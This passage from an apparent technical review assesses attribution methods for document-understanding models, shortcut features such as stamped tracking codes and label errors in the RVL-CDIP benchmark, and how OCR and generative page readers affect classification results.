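Saifullah and colleagues applied the methods to BERT, RoBERTa, LayoutLMv3 and LiLT, a model that uses text and layout but no image. They used eight datasets and 17 measures of explanation quality, covering faithfulness, simplicity, stability under small changes to the input, and formal conditions such as whether the scores add up to the output.

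The method called "occlusion" in *DocXEval* slides a window over the input, hiding eight neighbouring tokens or one patch-sized square at a time. It ranked best for faithfulness, followed by raw attention weights, a version of occlusion that removes one group at a time, and integrated gradients. The simplest gradient methods ranked lowest on most measures, though many differences between methods were not statistically significant.

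Two of the measures were unreliable. Monotonicity checks whether the model's output changes steadily as features are replaced in order of importance. It scores each explanation as either 0 or 1, and a tiny fluctuation is enough for a 0, so nearly every explanation failed. Infidelity, which adds random noise to the input, gave almost the same value for every method except the two based on attention. Neither measure correlated with the other measures of faithfulness.

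Occlusion's first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the faithfulness measures work the same way occlusion does. Both replace features with baselines and record the change in output, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same baselines for both. Basu and Chakraborty's results for text showed how much such rankings can depend on the way features are removed. The study also included no pages with a planted shortcut, which would have provided an independent check on the rankings.

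The low rank of sampled Shapley values is also weak evidence about the method, because the researchers allowed only 200 altered copies per explanation. On a page with 200 words, LayoutLMv3 has about 800 features to score, and a regression can't determine 800 unknowns from 200 results.

### Most of the credit in the image, or most in the text

To find out which kind of input mattered most, Saifullah and colleagues took the 10% of features with the highest importance on each page and counted how many belonged to each kind. The three methods that did best overall gave different answers for LayoutLMv3:

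| Task and dataset | Raw attention | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pages, RVL-CDIP | Up to 80% image | Mainly image, with moderate text and layout | Mainly text, with moderate layout |
| Classifying pages, DocLayNet | Almost all image | Image and text, varying by class | More layout and image than on RVL-CDIP |
| Labelling receipts, CORD | Moderate image | Almost no image | Almost no image |

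A validator would report that the RVL-CDIP classifier relies mainly on words if they ran only integrated gradients, but mainly on the page's appearance if they examined only attention.

Part of this disagreement comes from how the methods count features. On a page with 200 words, occlusion and integrated gradients rank 600 word features and 196 image patches, so choosing features at random would put 25% of them in the image. Raw attention has no separate scores for order and boxes, so it ranks 200 words and 196 patches, and random choice would put 49% in the image. The 80% is still well above that, but the shares for different methods aren't directly comparable.

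The methods also measure different things. A high attention weight on a patch in a later layer may reflect information about the text that earlier layers moved there. On one budget page, integrated gradients gave some words a high positive score for their text and a negative score for their position, and the two nearly cancelled out. Such a word can still add to the count for text.

The text and the image may also contain much of the same information about a page's type. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that BERT reached 92.3% accuracy from the text alone and DiT, a transformer for page images, 92.8% from the image alone. When either source is enough for most pages, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

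The validator therefore can't tell from these percentages whether the classifier relies more on text or on the image. A direct test would replace the whole image with the average one, keep the words and count how many labels change, then do the reverse. Findings on which occlusion and integrated gradients agree are a better starting point. Both methods attributed almost none of the labelling of fields on receipts and forms to the image. If hiding the image also leaves those labels unchanged, a developer could omit the image to save computation.

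### Where on the page, and which words

For field labelling, *DocXEval* also measures where the credit falls around the word the model is labelling. It adds up the scores of words in the same row and in the same column, and calculates how far the credit spreads across the page.

On the receipts in SROIE and CORD, occlusion and raw attention gave much more credit to the labelled word's row than to its column. This makes sense for addresses, dates and company names, which usually run along a line. Integrated gradients spread the credit widely and favoured neither direction. On another set of receipts, attention gave nearly all the credit to the labelled word itself. Because that word belongs to both its row and its column, attention had high values for both and almost no spread.

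Saifullah and colleagues then listed the words that most often appeared among the top 1% for each class. These included "Dear", "Mr." and "Dr." for letters in RVL-CDIP, and "University", "Department" and "Vol." for scientific publications. "Tobacco", "Cigarette" and "Healthy" also ranked high for several classes, although they have no obvious connection to a page's type. Function words such as "the" were the most frequent in every class.

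These lists count how often a word gets a high score but don't correct for how often the word occurs, as Shi and colleagues did for news articles. In an archive of tobacco companies' papers, "tobacco" may rank high partly because it is on so many pages. Some words that look suspicious may also be reasonable for a classifier to use. Saifullah and colleagues consider "December" and "31." irrelevant to financial reports in DocLayNet, but many companies' financial years end on December 31.

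The lists of frequent words can also miss a shortcut whose text changes from page to page. In the heatmap of the budget page, integrated gradients gave the document's identity number a strongly negative score. Almost every page has a different number, so none would appear on the lists.

### The stamped numbers

Larson and Leach examined the tracking numbers that parties to the lawsuits had stamped on RVL-CDIP pages. In a sample of 11,200 pages, 92% had at least one. Pages of the same type tend to have neighbouring numbers, possibly because companies filed similar documents together. About 99.9% of the numbers on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

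A classifier that used only features of the codes, such as their digits and position, chose the correct one of 16 labels 69.2% of the time. Guessing would give about 6%. To test whether models trained on whole pages rely on the codes, Larson and Leach covered them with white pixels on the test pages and deleted them from the OCR text. The table shows accuracy after this change, along with two other tests:

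| Model | Input | Original test pages | Codes erased | No duplicate found in training | Pages from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Image | 92.8% | 89.4% | 90.4% | 71.2% |
| Donut | Image | 95.2% | 84.2% | 93.4% | 78.9% |
| BERT | Text | 92.3% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 86.6% |
| LayoutLM | Text and layout | 93.4% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, layout and image | 94.8% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 83.7% |
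| SigLIP 2 | Image, no training on RVL-CDIP | 54.0% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 93.1% |

Donut, which works from the page image without an OCR program, lost 11 points of accuracy. SigLIP 2, which matches images with captions, chose among the category names without training on RVL-CDIP. Its accuracy rose slightly, so erasing the codes did not make the pages harder to classify in general. The white rectangles themselves could still have confused Donut. Covering blank areas of the same size elsewhere on the page would test this.

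The codes mattered most where the labels were doubtful. On 3,553 test pages that fit no category, fit several or remained uncertain, erasing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy by 12 to 18 points, compared with 2 to 4 points on the rest. When a page's content doesn't support its label, a model can still use the code to guess the label from the archive's numbering. When Larson and Leach corrected the training labels, LayoutLMv3 lost only 0.1 points without the codes, on a test set that left out the doubtful pages.

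### Wrong labels and repeated pages

RVL-CDIP has no published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages over about two years. By these criteria, 10.5% of the labels are wrong or incomplete. The rate is 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters, largely because many pages labeled as letters are memos. Larson and Leach acknowledge that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and another team might have counted fewer errors there.

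The highest published accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. On 1,166 test pages with a corrected label, LayoutLMv3 predicted the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. Another problem is that 54 test pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online. All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified every one as an advertisement, because most such notices in the dataset have that label.

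Larson and Leach also found that 35.2% of test pages, and 82.2% of those in the specification class, have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. They count two copies of a form with different entries as near-duplicates, because the shared template determines the page's type. Trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a detected duplicate, while SigLIP 2's accuracy hardly changed. Some of the loss came from wrong labels, which are more common on these pages. With corrected labels in both training and testing, the loss was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

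Some of these defects raise measured accuracy and others lower it. LayoutLMv3's score rose from 94.8% to 96.5% after Larson and Leach corrected the labels, erased the codes and left out the test pages with duplicates. A benchmark score can therefore understate how well a model does the task, even if the model has learned shortcuts.

### Pages that don't come from the tobacco archive

The last column of the table covers 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them created after 2006 and never printed and scanned. DiT scored almost 22 points lower on these pages, while LayoutLM, which received no image in this experiment, scored 2.4 points lower. The image models had apparently learned what the archive's scans look like.

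LayoutLMv3 lost 11 points, with the loss concentrated in handwritten pages, of which it classified only 16% to 31% correctly, depending on the training run. Training on corrected labels raised this to 93%, and its accuracy on all the new pages to 97.2%, so much of the loss came from errors in the original training labels. The loss therefore does not clearly support the finding from attention and occlusion that the model relies heavily on the image.

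SigLIP 2's jump from 54.0% to 93.1% may partly reflect an easier test, because Larson and Leach included only unambiguous examples of 12 of the 16 categories. The trained models had the same advantage and still did worse than on the original test pages.

Accuracy also depends on the OCR program. With the same architecture and training settings, text from Amazon's Textract gave 4.1 to 8.3 points higher accuracy than text from the open-source Tesseract. On handwritten pages, the two programs' outputs shared only 9% of their words. A heatmap of a model's text input shows the words the OCR program returned, which may differ from those on the page, so an auditor should compare the two before interpreting the heatmap.

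### Generative models that read pages

Many newer systems skip the OCR program. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) describes how general-purpose models from the leading developers now take page images as input and increasingly do well on long documents without a special architecture.

In *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification*, Heyne, Frikel and Riccio (2026) compared four models on RVL-CDIP, and the fine-tuned LayoutLMv3 and Donut beat two prompted Qwen3 models. They conclude that specialised models are better for pages with complex layouts and that the image contributes most to reliable classification. But only the fine-tuned models could learn RVL-CDIP's codes, repeated templates and wrong labels. In Larson and Leach's tests, four language models that received only OCR text scored 57% to 68% on RVL-CDIP and 78% to 88% on the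 pages from other sources, where Donut scored 79%. Comparing models with different inputs also doesn't show which input any one of them relies on.

*Found but Not Read* (2026) reports that giving a model extracted text instead of page images helped when the answer was in ordinary text and hurt when it was in a chart or figure. The difference between the two effects was 13.1 percentage points. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) found that adding page images made the choice of text-extraction program matter much less for documents created digitally, but results on scanned documents remained sensitive to that choice.

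A generative model can also replace the text on a page with more probable text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-OCR with scrambled words. The model transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", the original word, but transcribed "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", as "expected". In a similar test in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), two other page-reading models reproduced only 3.0% and 5.8% of the altered words on an average page.

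Substitution tests on page images can be hard to interpret because the model may misread the new text. Suppose an auditor replaces a supplier's name on an invoice with an invented one and the model's answer stays the same. The model may not rely on the name, or it may have read the invented name as a familiar one. Asking the model to transcribe the edited line would help distinguish these explanations, although it may read the line differently when it classifies the page.
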